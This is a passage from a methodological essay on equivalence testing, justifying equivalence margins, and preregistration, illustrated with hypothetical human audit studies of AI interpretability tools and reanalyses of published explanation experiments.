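Harms and Lakens analysed one invented dataset with all of these methods. In it, 332 people took a meditation class and 332 stayed on a waiting list. Back pain, measured on a 100-millimetre scale, fell by 1.9 millimetres more in the meditation group than in the waiting-list group. The ordinary test wasn't significant (p = .10). With a margin of ±9 millimetres, the equivalence test passed easily, and the 95% most credible values (−4.2 to 0.3) lay well inside that range. The Bayes factor was only 2.95 to 1 in favour of no effect, which is weak evidence by convention.

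These results are compatible because the methods test different hypotheses. The equivalence test and the region of practical equivalence both show clearly that the effect is smaller than 9 millimetres. The Bayes factor compares an effect of exactly zero with an alternative, based on earlier therapies, that allows for both small and large effects. An observed reduction of 1.9 millimetres doesn't distinguish well between those two hypotheses.

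Bayes factors can also compare ranges of effects, such as those inside the margin with those outside it. Van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues (2019), in *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*, develop a version for each kind of trial. Linde and colleagues recommended this approach over TOST because, in their simulations, TOST rarely found equivalence in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson reran the simulations after adjusting every method so that it falsely found equivalence at the same rate. The differences almost disappeared, though TOST still did somewhat worse in small samples.

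In the audit study, the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods comes from a high rate of false equivalence findings. With 30 people per group and a prior with a standard deviation of 10 points, an observed difference of 2 points gives a Bayes factor of 3.7 in favour of a true difference within ±5 points. That passes the common threshold of 3, so even a study this small would count as evidence of equivalence. But the same rule would declare equivalence in about 32% of studies of a tool that truly adds 5 points. To bring that rate down to 5%, Campbell and Gustafson had to use thresholds between 4 and 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. Bayesian methods don't make a small study informative, but they are a good choice when there is solid earlier evidence for the prior.

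### Objections to equivalence tests

A badly run study is more likely to pass an equivalence test, because careless participants and poor measurement make the conditions look alike. In an ordinary test, these faults usually hide real effects, so a significant result is impressive despite them. For example, if the planted flaw is so well hidden that nearly everyone scores between 0 and 10, the standard deviation might be 3 points. Then 20 people per arm would be enough to "show" that the tool makes no difference, although it might help a great deal with flaws that people can find.

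The FDA, the US drug regulator, accepts non-inferiority as evidence that a drug works only if the trial could have told effective treatments from ineffective ones (*E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, 2001). The European Medicines Agency recommends checking this, where ethics allow, with a three-arm trial in which patients receive the new drug, an established drug or a placebo, and the established drug has to beat the placebo. Interpretability researchers can usually run a similar check without harming anyone. In an audit study, they could give a third group a strong hint about where to look. If the hint doesn't raise scores, the study can't show that the tool is useless. A placebo explanation couldn't replace the hint, because nobody expects a placebo to help.

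Even a sensitive study's result applies only to the task and measure it used. Lakens notes that a different measure might reveal a meaningful effect. An average effect near zero can also hide the fact that a tool helps novices and misleads experts. Sceptics can rerun the study with other people and other model flaws.

Researchers can make almost any result pass by widening the margin, so Lakens wants them to set it in advance and state it in the abstract whenever they claim equivalence there. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* offers model wording that gives the margin, the reason for it and the 90% interval. In its example, the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.20 standard deviations and the margin is ±0.20, so the result passes by an amount too small to show at two decimal places. Readers can see how close it was only because the report includes both the interval and the margin.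 A good sentence for the audit study would be: "The tool raised scores by 2 points (90% interval −0.7 to 4.7), so we can reject effects of 5 points or more in either direction." Someone who cares about a 3-point benefit can then see that the study hasn't ruled it out.

Statisticians also object that TOST has needlessly low power in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson include a more powerful test in their simulations. With 30 people per group and a margin of ±5 points, researchers using it would conclude equivalence whenever the observed difference was smaller than about half a point. That keeps the rate of false equivalence at 5%, but power is still only about 8% when the tool has no effect. Researchers would also be claiming equivalence with a 90% interval from about −9 to 9 points, which few readers would accept. Lakens considers the gain too small to justify the added complexity, and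 that seems right at these sample sizes.

Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, rejects equivalence testing. Lindley argues that treating two drugs as equivalent is a decision, so it should depend on the costs and benefits of each choice, which a significance test leaves out. This argument is strong for a single organisation deciding whether to buy a tool. A free tool that probably adds 2 points may be worth using even if it passes an equivalence test, while an expensive one may not be worth buying even if the result is undetermined. But a published study has many readers with different costs, so no single calculation will suit them all. If the study reports an equivalence test with its margin and interval, each reader can judge the result against their own costs and benefits. The researchers still have to take costs and benefits into account, and in practice they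 do so when they choose the margin.

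## How small must an effect be to stop mattering?

The same data can pass an equivalence test at one margin and fail it at another, and the data can't show which margin is right. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether safeguards, such as an explanation of the decision, matter more to job seekers when the hiring AI makes more errors. For explanations, the 90% interval for this change was −0.011 to 0.030, well inside the margin of ±0.05. The result would have failed at ±0.03, because the upper end was 0.0304 before rounding.

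### From costs to a margin

The best margin comes from a decision that someone has to make. Suppose a developer audits 40 models a year and is considering a tool that would cost $60,000 a year in fees and staff time, or $1,500 per audit. One model in ten has a serious flaw, and each flaw that auditors miss costs $100,000 on average. If the tool raises the share of flaws they find by g, it saves 0.1 × g × $100,000 per audit. It breaks even when

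g = cost per audit / (share of models with a flaw × cost of a missed flaw) = 1,500 / (0.1 × 100,000) = 0.15

so a gain of less than 15 percentage points isn't worth paying for. If auditors find half of the flaws without the tool, and the tool does nothing, a one-sided test needs about 140 people per group to rule out a gain that large with 80% power.

A pass justifies this developer, and others with similar costs, in not buying the tool. Someone who wanted to dismiss the tool could assume only one model in twenty has a flaw, which doubles the margin to 30 points. Researchers should therefore publish the inputs along with the margin. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the tool makes auditors wrongly flag another 5% of the sound models, at $5,000 each, that adds $225 per audit and raises the break-even gain to about 17 points.

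Now suppose that a missed flaw costs $1 million. The margin falls to 1.5 points, and ruling out a gain that small takes nearly 14,000 people per group. No realistic study could show that the tool isn't worth buying, so "no significant difference" should carry very little weight in deciding whether to buy it. The same gain may be worthless in a routine task. If a tool for sorting customer complaints costs $1 per complaint and a mistake costs $5, the tool has to raise accuracy by 20 points to pay for itself.

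Losses and gains can also matter unequally, so the two edges of the margin needn't be the same distance from zero, as Lakens notes. On the 100-point audit scale, a developer might reject a loss of 2 points but see no use in a gain below 5, which gives a margin of −2 to +5. With 300 people per group, an observed benefit of 2 points passes (90% interval −0.7 to 4.7). An observed difference of zero fails, because its interval of −2.7 to 2.7 includes an unacceptable loss. If the tool has no effect, 80% power requires about 1,240 people per group, compared with 275 for a margin of ±5. Researchers may be tempted to relax whichever edge the data are likely to cross, so each edge needs its own justification.

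### When nobody has worked out the costs

Other methods don't require an estimate of costs, but passing the equivalence test then supports a narrower claim. The table applies four of them to the audit experiment, where the standard deviation is 20 points. The sample sizes give roughly 80% power if the tool has no effect.

| Basis for the margin | Margin (points) | People per group | What a pass supports |
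|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change users notice, assumed to be 9 points | ±9 | 85 | Users wouldn't notice a difference as small as the average one |
| Effect that an earlier study with 20 people per group had 33% power to detect | Below +10 | 50 | The earlier study was too small to be good evidence of a benefit |
| Effect that 100 people per group can rule out | ±8.3 | 100 | Any effect is smaller than this budget allows researchers to study |
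| Conventional small effect, d = 0.2 | ±4 | 429 | The effect is small by a general convention |

**Noticeable changes.** Harms and Lakens explain that the 9-millimetre margin for back pain in the previous section is the change at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". Researchers comparing two ways of describing SAE features could set a margin similarly, by asking people which of two descriptions is clearer and finding how far the clarity ratings must differ before people can tell.

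This kind of margin suits ratings of clarity or comfort much better than performance. Auditors can't feel that they are missing 5% more flaws, and in the meal experiment most people preferred the explanations with which they missed more of the AI's errors. An average can also hide a noticeable benefit, since a tool that adds 12 points for a third of users and nothing for the rest has an average gain of only 4. Researchers could also inflate the margin by basing it on inattentive raters, who notice only large differences.

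*Small telescopes* (Simonsohn, 2015) proposed using a replication to test whether the original study was large enough to have detected the effect it reported. The test sets the margin at the effect size the original study had 33% power to detect. If the true effect is smaller than that, the original study had less than a one in three chance of detecting it.

Suppose a study with 20 auditors per group reported that a tool helps. It had 33% power to detect a benefit of about 10 points, so a replication would try to rule out benefits of 10 points or more. Data Colada gives the sample required for the replication as 2.5 times the original, here 50 per group. The replication of the organic-food experiment also set its margin this way. The original had 21 people per group, which gives a margin of d = 0.48. Lakens converts this to 0.384 scale points, but with the reported standard deviation of 0.894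 the margin should be about 0.43. The test was slightly stricter than intended, so its conclusion still holds.

Reteig, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, applied the method to their own earlier finding about brain stimulation and attention. The new correlation was significantly weaker than the correlation their first study had 33% power to detect. They say this means the original evidence for the effect was not very convincing, but doesn't show that the effect is absent. They also cite simulations in which equivalence tests of replications were too lenient under publication bias and too strict in small samples.

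A poor original study produces a wide margin. With only 10 auditors per group, the original would have had 33% power to detect a benefit of about 14 points. Someone who ruled out a benefit that large and concluded that the tool doesn't work would be badly overclaiming, because a 10-point benefit could still be well worth having.

Lakens suggests basing the equivalence margin on the available sample when neither theory nor practical considerations establish which effects matter. A team that can afford 100 auditors per group would set its margin at ±0.41 standard deviations. The reasoning is partly circular, since a team that recruits fewer people gets a wider margin. With 20 per group, the margin would be about ±19 points. Lakens answers that such an enormous margin shows readers how little the study can rule out, but readers can see this only if the margin is in units they understand.

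Equivalence testing also requires an accurate count of independent observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability paper without human participants, set a margin of ±0.4 standard deviations before the run and passed with an interval of −0.334 to 0.139. Its 195 test items came from only 75 prompts. The minimum detectable effect was 0.335 if each item counts as independent, but it could be as high as 0.54 if items from the same prompt are redundant. The paper therefore limits its claim to the items tested.

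A team comparing two explanation styles might simply choose a conventional value, such as d = 0.2, as its equivalence margin. Lakens considers such benchmarks usable, but only as a last resort. Their main weakness is that the margin widens in raw points as measurement gets worse. If careless scoring raises the standard deviation from 20 points to 30, a margin of d = 0.2 grows from ±4 points to ±6. Conventional values can also be too strict. Some methodologists want replications to rule out effects of d = 0.1, which takes 1,713 people per group. Lakens thinks this demand is unfair when the original researchers didn't make such a precise prediction.

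*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as an energy budget or a known level of noise, instead of a round number. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code review, set one of its smallest effects of interest in its plan, at an odds ratio of 1.15 per tenfold increase in repository size. The paper at least makes this number easy to judge by explaining that anything smaller would change the outcome by less than one percentage point.

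### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

In the previous section, the audit study with 30 people per group had a 90% interval of −6.6 to 10.6 points. After seeing that interval, a researcher could set a margin of ±11 points and report that the tool makes no difference. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that anyone who sets the margin this way will always find equivalence, whatever the true effect. They also cite a calculation in which an identical repeat of such a study would find equivalence at the same margin only about half the time.

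They argue that a margin chosen late can still be valid if it is independent of the data. The makers of an inhaled insulin failed to show that it was better than an older treatment, and they had not set a non-inferiority margin. The FDA still accepted non-inferiority because the upper end of the interval was 0.3, below the standard margin of 0.4 for insulins. Interpretability research has no standard margins, so a margin chosen late is much harder to defend.

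A margin set in advance can still be too wide. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met a margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and related events. The FDA's advisers later judged that margin too wide, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that someone without a stake in the result choose the margin.

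Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, would largely abandon fixed margins because researchers can rarely justify them objectively. They propose reporting the smallest bound that the data support and letting each reader apply it. In the audit study with 300 people per group, the upper bound on the benefit is 4.7 points. A developer who values each point at $1,000 can conclude with 95% confidence that it gives up less than $4,700 by not buying the tool. Researchers must still fix the confidence level in advance, unless they use the more cautious bounds that Koobs and Koning develop for choosing it afterwards.

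Campbell and Gustafson accept reporting an interval but consider it less formal than an equivalence test. The disagreement matters little if researchers report the bound without claiming equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls its data-based margins "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence from them. The paper treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is wider than any margin it could defend.

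### How much could an explanation help?

A margin also depends on how much improvement is possible. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes three quantities, each measured by how well someone does on a specified decision task.

Suppose people have to judge whether a model has a flaw, and half of the models do. Always giving the same answer is right 50% of the time. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how the available evidence relates to flaws, would be right 80% of the time. This 30-point difference is the *theoretic value*, the best achievable gain. If people without explanations score 72%, and even an ideal judge could get no more than 72% from their answers alone, then the *human-complementary value* is the 8 points between 72% and 80%. If people with explanations score 75%, the *behavioural value* is 3 points. Only the behavioural value requires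 an experiment with explanations.

The ideal judge gains nothing from an explanation, because a program computes the explanation from the input and the model's output, which the judge already has. Any benefit to people must therefore come from helping them use information they already have.

Guo and colleagues don't discuss equivalence margins, but the first two quantities matter for choosing one. If an explanation must add 15 points to be worthwhile and only 8 are available, it can't succeed on this task, so the experiment is unnecessary. If 5 of those 8 points would be enough, the explanation still has to deliver most of the possible gain. If only 2 points are available, any explanation that does no harm will pass a ±5-point equivalence test given enough participants, so we learn almost nothing about its quality from a pass. Researchers should then choose a harder task. To find out how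 well people already do, they only need a pilot without explanations.

Gains can sometimes exceed these limits. People who score 45%, worse than a constant guess, could gain 35 points, which is more than the theoretic value. (Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people how common flaws are would help.) If people give informative answers but say "flaw" too often, correcting that could also add more than the human-complementary value. The safest ceiling is the ideal judge's score minus the score people get without explanations.

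Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments with human participants. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided decisions gained only about 10 points of accuracy over a constant guess, roughly a fifth of the theoretical maximum gain, leaving room for about 40 more. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may have had little to do with the explanations' content.

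In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Explanation | Book reviews | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| For the model's most likely answer | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| For both possible answers | 0 (−1 to 1.4) | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Switching between those two | 1 (0 to 2) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
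| Produced by experts | 0 (−1 to 1) | 0 (−1 to 1) |

None of these intervals extends above 2 points, so they are evidence against a sizeable benefit, and one kind of explanation made people's decisions slightly worse. If the analysis resampled single decisions instead of people, however, the intervals are too narrow. Almost none of the explanations contained information that people's own decisions lacked, and Guo and colleagues write that their framework would have predicted the poor results. That claim goes a little too far because, by their own account, an explanation with no new information can still help people make better use of the text. A prediction published before an experiment would be a better test of the framework.

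The ceilings in both reanalyses are also approximate. Guo and colleagues estimated what an ideal judge could achieve by grouping similar texts, because otherwise the judge could memorise the answer to each one. They warn that people who see the original texts may beat a benchmark calculated from groups, and participants in both experiments read the original reviews.

The framework can also handle cases where some errors are worse than others. In its medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1. If that amount is 0.5, finding one more sick patient is worth as much as sparing one more healthy patient a biopsy. If it is 0.1, finding the sick patient is worth nine times as much. Two explanations that raise accuracy equally can therefore have very different value, so a margin in plain accuracy would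 be misleading. When nobody knows the right score for skipping the biopsy, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over the whole range of possible scores and reporting the worst case.

### A rating study that defends its margin

In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional translators to rate Korean translations from 0 to 100. Some documents came from a single translation system, while others were patchworks of several systems' output, with abrupt changes in terminology and politeness. If the rating method is sensitive to coherence, the patchworks should have scored lower.

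Kim and colleagues set a margin of ±3 points in advance because it is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. Coherent documents scored 1 point lower on average, with a 90% interval of −2.05 to 0.04, which falls within the margin, so the result passed the equivalence test. In a separate check, readers who had to pick out the passage by a single translator chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time, so the equivalence can't be explained by readers being unable to see the difference.

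Few rating studies justify their margin this openly, but neither reason is very strong. The first is the conventional value again. The second compares an average with individual ratings, but a difference between averages of many ratings can be meaningful even if it is much smaller than the disagreement between two raters about one text. These ratings are meant to rank translation systems, and the ten translation sources in the study (nine systems and a human reference) were on average only about 1.6 points apart. A shift of 3 points that affected some systems more than others could easily change their order. Kim and colleagues tested the rankings separately and found the agreement too uncertain to meet their own threshold.

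They also report that the scores pass at ±5 and ±7, which follows from passing at ±3. A narrower margin would have been more informative. The scores still pass at ±2.5 but narrowly fail at ±2, so it remains open whether they differ by as much as 2 points.

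## What do preregistration and registered reports add?

Any choice researchers make after seeing the data is risky, including which equivalence margin to use, which outcome to report, and which participants to exclude. Preregistration means publicly recording these choices before seeing the data. With a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

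### How free choices produce findings

Suppose the audit tool does nothing, and researchers test its effect on several outcomes at the .05 threshold. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in k tests is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for five tests and 40% for ten. The chance of at least one false positive in the tool's favour is about half as large, at 12% and 22%. Outcomes from the same people usually correlate, but this helps less than one might hope. If every pair of outcomes correlates at 0.5, the chance of a false positive is still about 18% with five tests and 29% with ten.

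Testing subgroups has a similar effect. Researchers who test everyone, then only the novices, then only the experts have about an 11.5% chance of at least one false positive if the two groups are the same size.

A typical study of explanations leaves many choices open. In the audit experiment, they would include these:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Report score, whether the person found the flaw, time taken, confidence, trust in the tool |
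| Exclusions | Nobody, people who failed an attention check, people who hardly opened the tool |
| Participants analysed | Everyone, novices, experts |
| Adjustment | With or without a baseline score |
| End of recruitment | At a planned number, or when the result looks clear |

The first four rows alone allow 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 analyses of one experiment. Many would give nearly the same answer, so the formula for independent tests doesn't apply, but the chance that at least one is significant is still far above 5%.

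Researchers don't have to run all 90 to have this problem. Suppose they notice that novices did better with the tool, sincerely conclude that it was always meant for novices, and run a single test on them. If the experts had done better, they would have run a different test and found an equally good reason for it. Either p-value would be misleading, because a p-value is valid only if they would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths.

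Some researchers choose their analyses to get a particular result. Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, cites a survey of 2,155 psychologists about ten questionable practices. The share who admitted to each practice ranged from 0.6% to 63.4%. But analyses also vary a great deal when researchers have no such aim. Ellis describes a project in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their results varied widely.

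A similar problem arises in machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how often people would share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 shares was almost 100% accurate. With the same data, the same kind of model explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. Few posts reach 10 shares, so high accuracy is easy to achieve on the first task. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result.

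Flexible analysis can also produce false claims of *no* effect. Suppose the tool truly changes five independent outcomes by exactly the equivalence margin. Each equivalence test then has up to a 5% chance of passing wrongly, so the chance that at least one passes is up to 23%. A company that wants to show its tool does no harm has as much freedom in its analysis as one that wants to show a benefit.

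### What preregistration fixes and what it leaves open

Researchers usually preregister by filling in a form on a website such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which stores the form with a time stamp. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reproduces the AsPredicted questions. To answer them, researchers state whether any data exist yet, what their hypothesis is, how they will measure the main outcome, what the conditions are, which analyses they will run, whom they will exclude and how many observations they will collect.

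This record shows readers which parts of the analysis came before the data and which came later. Readers who check it can tell if a researcher has presented a surprising result for novices as the original hypothesis. In *Practical routes to preregistration*, Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025) follow Lakens in arguing that preregistration lets readers judge how severely a hypothesis was tested, but doesn't guarantee a severe test. A severe test is one that could easily have shown the hypothesis to be false.

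Researchers can still change a preregistered plan. Defenders of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison", and ask only that researchers report what they changed and why. Unplanned analyses are also allowed if the paper labels them as exploratory.

Preregistration may prompt researchers to notice weaknesses in their plan, but following the plan exactly doesn't fix them. If researchers preregister ten independent outcomes and don't correct for the number of tests, they still have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. If they preregister 20 people per arm, they still have only a 34% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit.

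A preregistered plan can also be a poor one. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) preregistered the exact instructions they would give a language model to summarise a panel discussion. They later disclosed the one sentence they had added, so readers can see exactly what they did. But they judged the summary "clearly insufficient" because it left out some of the speakers' important arguments, and they wrote their own.

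Vague plans are hard to spot because they can sound like commitments. For example, "We will exclude inattentive participants" leaves the researchers free to decide who was inattentive after seeing the scores. Committing to exclude anyone who fails both attention checks removes that freedom.

Preregistration also does little to get null results published. It makes unpublished studies easier to find, but only if the plan is public. Binney and colleagues note that researchers can keep a plan private for up to four years on OSF and indefinitely on AsPredicted. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could register several plans and reveal only the one that worked.

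### The two stages of a registered report

A registered report splits peer review in two. Baldwin and Larsson (2024), in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, describe the process:

1. The researchers submit the background, hypotheses and methods before they collect data. Reviewers judge whether the question is important and the methods are sound, and may ask for changes. If the plan is good enough, the journal accepts the paper in principle.
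2. The researchers run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether they followed the plan, labelled any extra analyses and interpreted the findings sensibly. If so, the journal publishes the paper, whatever the results.

When a journal accepts a study before the results are known, it can't select papers by their results. In the earlier example of 1,000 small studies of a tool that truly adds 4 points, the significant benefits averaged about 15 points. If journals had accepted all 1,000 plans in advance and published every result, the published average would have been about 4 points. Researchers would also have had less reason to search for a significant result, because publication wouldn't have depended on one.

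Reviewers can also correct the design before anyone takes part. A reviewer who checked the margin against the sample size could have warned Tomihari and colleagues that their equivalence tests were impossible to pass.

Registered reports give researchers less flexibility and delay the start of a study, which can be a serious obstacle when participants are rare. Binney and colleagues looked at the 62 registered reports that *Cortex*, the journal that introduced the format, accepted between 2018 and 2022. Only one involved people with a neuropsychological condition, compared with nearly half of the 145 standard articles the journal accepted in 2022. Researchers who need professional auditors could easily face the same difficulty. Some journals now offer more flexible versions, and researchers can also publish a peer-reviewed protocol, which gets outside criticism before the study starts but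 doesn't commit the journal to publishing the results.

### Do they change what researchers report?

The evidence comes mostly from psychology. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports one new comparison and summarises three earlier ones by Scheel and colleagues, Schäfer and Schwarz, and Toth and colleagues. All four recorded the share of positive results, roughly those that supported the hypothesis or were statistically significant.

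| Comparison | Preregistered studies included | Positive results in these | Positive results in standard studies | Results counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% | First hypothesis tested in each paper |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% | First result on the main question |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% | All formally stated hypotheses |
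| van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary preregistrations only | 69% | 68% | First result for each preregistered hypothesis, but nearly all results in standard studies |

Scheel and colleagues found by far the largest gap when they compared registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis". The standard papers reported support for 96% of their hypotheses. Selection by result is a much more plausible explanation for so few failures than nearly all the hypotheses being true and the studies being large enough to confirm them. Psychologists often run underpowered studies, which should fail to detect many real effects.

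Schäfer and Schwarz compared preregistered papers with 900 others, ten from each of 90 randomly chosen journals. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.16 in the preregistered papers and 0.36 in the rest. This gap is consistent with flexible analysis and selective publication exaggerating effects, though the two groups also studied different questions.

van den Akker and colleagues tried to make the groups more alike. They took 193 studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge and paired each with a study from the same year that cited many of the same works but had no preregistration. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, and found neither. The average effect was 0.29 with preregistration and 0.36 without (p = .175).

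These null results don't rule out a difference. Converted to percentages, the 99% interval for positive results is consistent with a share of about 55% to 79% in preregistered studies, compared with 68% in standard studies. The interval for the difference in effect size runs from 0.12 lower to 0.04 higher in preregistered studies. A gap as large as the one Schäfer and Schwarz found is therefore unlikely, but preregistered effects could still be a third smaller.

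The way van den Akker and colleagues counted results may also have hidden a difference. They couldn't reliably identify the main hypotheses in the standard studies, so they counted minor results along with the main ones. They think this lowered those studies' share of positive results. If so, comparing only the main hypotheses might well have supported their prediction.

They did find clear differences in planning. Among the preregistered studies, 55% based their sample size on a power analysis, compared with 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 rather than 116. With these samples split equally between two groups, the minimum detectable effect would fall from about d = 0.52 to 0.38. Other evidence on sample size is mixed. Schäfer and Schwarz found that preregistered studies had larger samples in designs with separate groups, but smaller samples in designs that tested each person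 in every condition. Toth and colleagues found that 72% of preregistered studies explained their sample size, compared with 29% of the others, but the studies with an explanation weren't larger.

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so those who did may be more careful or have more reason to expect criticism. Researchers may also choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, since a null result won't prevent publication. That would produce more null results even if the format didn't change how anyone analysed the data. Baldwin and Larsson cite a study that partly addresses this problem by matching registered reports with ordinary articles on topic, author and journal. Reviewers rated the registered reports higher for rigour and overall quality, but these ratings don't measure how many findings are true.

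Van den Akker and colleagues were also limited to published studies. If preregistration produced more null results but journals rejected them, the published papers would look much the same as before. The larger gap for registered reports fits this explanation, since that format also removes selection by journals. It is still hard to say how much of the gap comes from the format, because the four comparisons counted results so differently.

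### Vague plans and quiet changes

Binney and colleagues report that preregistrations vary greatly in quality, and that few if any journals, even those that award badges for preregistration, require editors or reviewers to compare the plan with the paper. Toth and colleagues found that only 43% of preregistered studies set a rule in advance for when to stop collecting data, compared with 2% of other studies.

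It can also be difficult to match a preregistered hypothesis to its result. Van den Akker and colleagues started with 259 papers containing preregistered studies, but they could match a result in the main text to a preregistered hypothesis in only 208 of them. The missing results may have been in tables or supplements, so this doesn't show that anyone hid them, but most readers would still have struggled to check.

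Their own paper shows how to handle a change of plan. They had preregistered an analysis that included hypotheses predicting no effect, but later realised that this made the comparison unfair, because they couldn't identify such hypotheses in the standard studies. They excluded these hypotheses, explained why, and reported the result both ways (p = .96 and p = .98), so readers can see for themselves that the change made no difference.

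### The debate in computing

Language-technology researchers were slow to adopt preregistration. When van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the field's main archive in 2021, they found four papers that mentioned it, and they knew of no journal in the field that offered registered reports. They argued for both, and suggested that researchers who can't plan a whole project in advance could preregister just the human evaluation of a model's output. Preregistering just the evaluation seems to suit interpretability research, where building a method usually takes a lot of trial and error but testing it on people doesn't have to.

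Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) reply in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who supports preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart points out that most NLP researchers reuse existing datasets, so they can find a pattern in the data and then "predict" it. Zeny answers that they should register before collecting data. As Socart says, this would rule out most studies in language technology, but a new human evaluation always produces new data, so researchers can register their plan before the first participant starts, as in a clinical trial.

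Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish, because one success shows that a technique can help, while showing that it doesn't help would require testing every version on every task. This is a good argument against sweeping negative claims, but people who test an interpretability tool usually ask about one version of it on one task. An equivalence test can support a negative answer to that narrower question. Zeny adds that researchers often exaggerate how far positive results generalise as well.

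Some of Socart's other objections are about incentives. Researchers who have publicly predicted a benefit may become more attached to it and interpret the results more generously. They may also register ideas early just to claim them, discouraging others from running the same study. Both seem possible, but Søgaard and colleagues offer thought experiments instead of data. Registered reports should reduce the temptation to interpret results generously, since a null result is as publishable as a positive one.

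The main disagreement is about how much harm mistakes do. Søgaard and colleagues argue that mistakes in language technology usually do little harm because others can quickly repeat the experiment, and that too much caution would suppress real discoveries. They therefore want to require preregistration only for hypothesis-testing research in areas where society can tolerate little risk, such as medical or legal decisions. Researchers could avoid the requirement by labelling their work exploratory.

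By that standard, the case for preregistration is strong when a study is meant to show that a safety tool works or does no harm. A false conclusion could lead auditors to approve a dangerous model, and an experiment that needs hundreds of new participants is slow to repeat. A pilot that explores how people use the same tool would not need preregistration.

Researchers in visualisation and human-computer interaction have raised a different objection. On a 2022 panel described by Besançon and colleagues, Miriah Meyer argued that preregistration doesn't suit design work, in which researchers keep revising their aims and methods, and could impose the values of hypothesis testing on it. The resulting paper largely accepts this. It recommends preregistration for controlled experiments and evaluations of techniques, but expresses much more doubt about it for design studies. Under this division,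 a team could design an explanation interface without preregistration, then preregister the experiment that compares it with no explanation.

Yearly conference deadlines leave little time for the two rounds of review that registered reports require. Besançon and colleagues point to the *Journal of Visualization and Interaction*, which accepts registered reports. Machine-learning researchers held workshops on preregistration at major conferences in 2019 and 2021, but Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign by 2023 that the workshops had changed practice.

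Hofman and colleagues adapted preregistration to machine learning with a two-part form. Researchers complete the first part before training any models, stating the question, the data, the measures of success and the methods they will compare. They complete the second after choosing a model but before using the test data. When machine-learning researchers tried the form on an example problem, it may have kept several of them from producing biased results. A similar second step would suit interpretability research, where developers would settle on the final version of a tool before the main human study begins.

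### A registered trial of explanations

Some experiments on explanations have been preregistered. In *No, this is not how it's supposed to be*, Bauer and colleagues (2025) registered a trial on how explanations affect the people who build models. They suspected that developers who see which features a model relies on might reject a good model because it contradicts their expectations.

They planned to recruit up to 200 professional developers to build models that predict German apartment prices. Half would get a tool that displays SHAP explanations, which show how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In each half, up to 50 developers would see the real feature names, and the same number would see masked names that gave them nothing to compare with their expectations.

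Bauer and colleagues registered the trial in March 2025, before data collection was due to start in April. As of late 2026, the registry lists no results, and no published paper appears to report any. Without the registration, outsiders probably wouldn't know that anyone had planned the study. But they still can't tell whether it found nothing, is awaiting publication or never took place.

The public record also shows that a registration can leave many choices of analysis open. The record lists four main outcomes: the developers' sense of ownership of their model, how far their expectations changed, how well they thought the model would perform and how well it actually performed. For each, one could test the effects of the explanations and the feature names, and the interaction between them. If all 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The public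 part includes no correction for multiple testing, though some of the registration is private.

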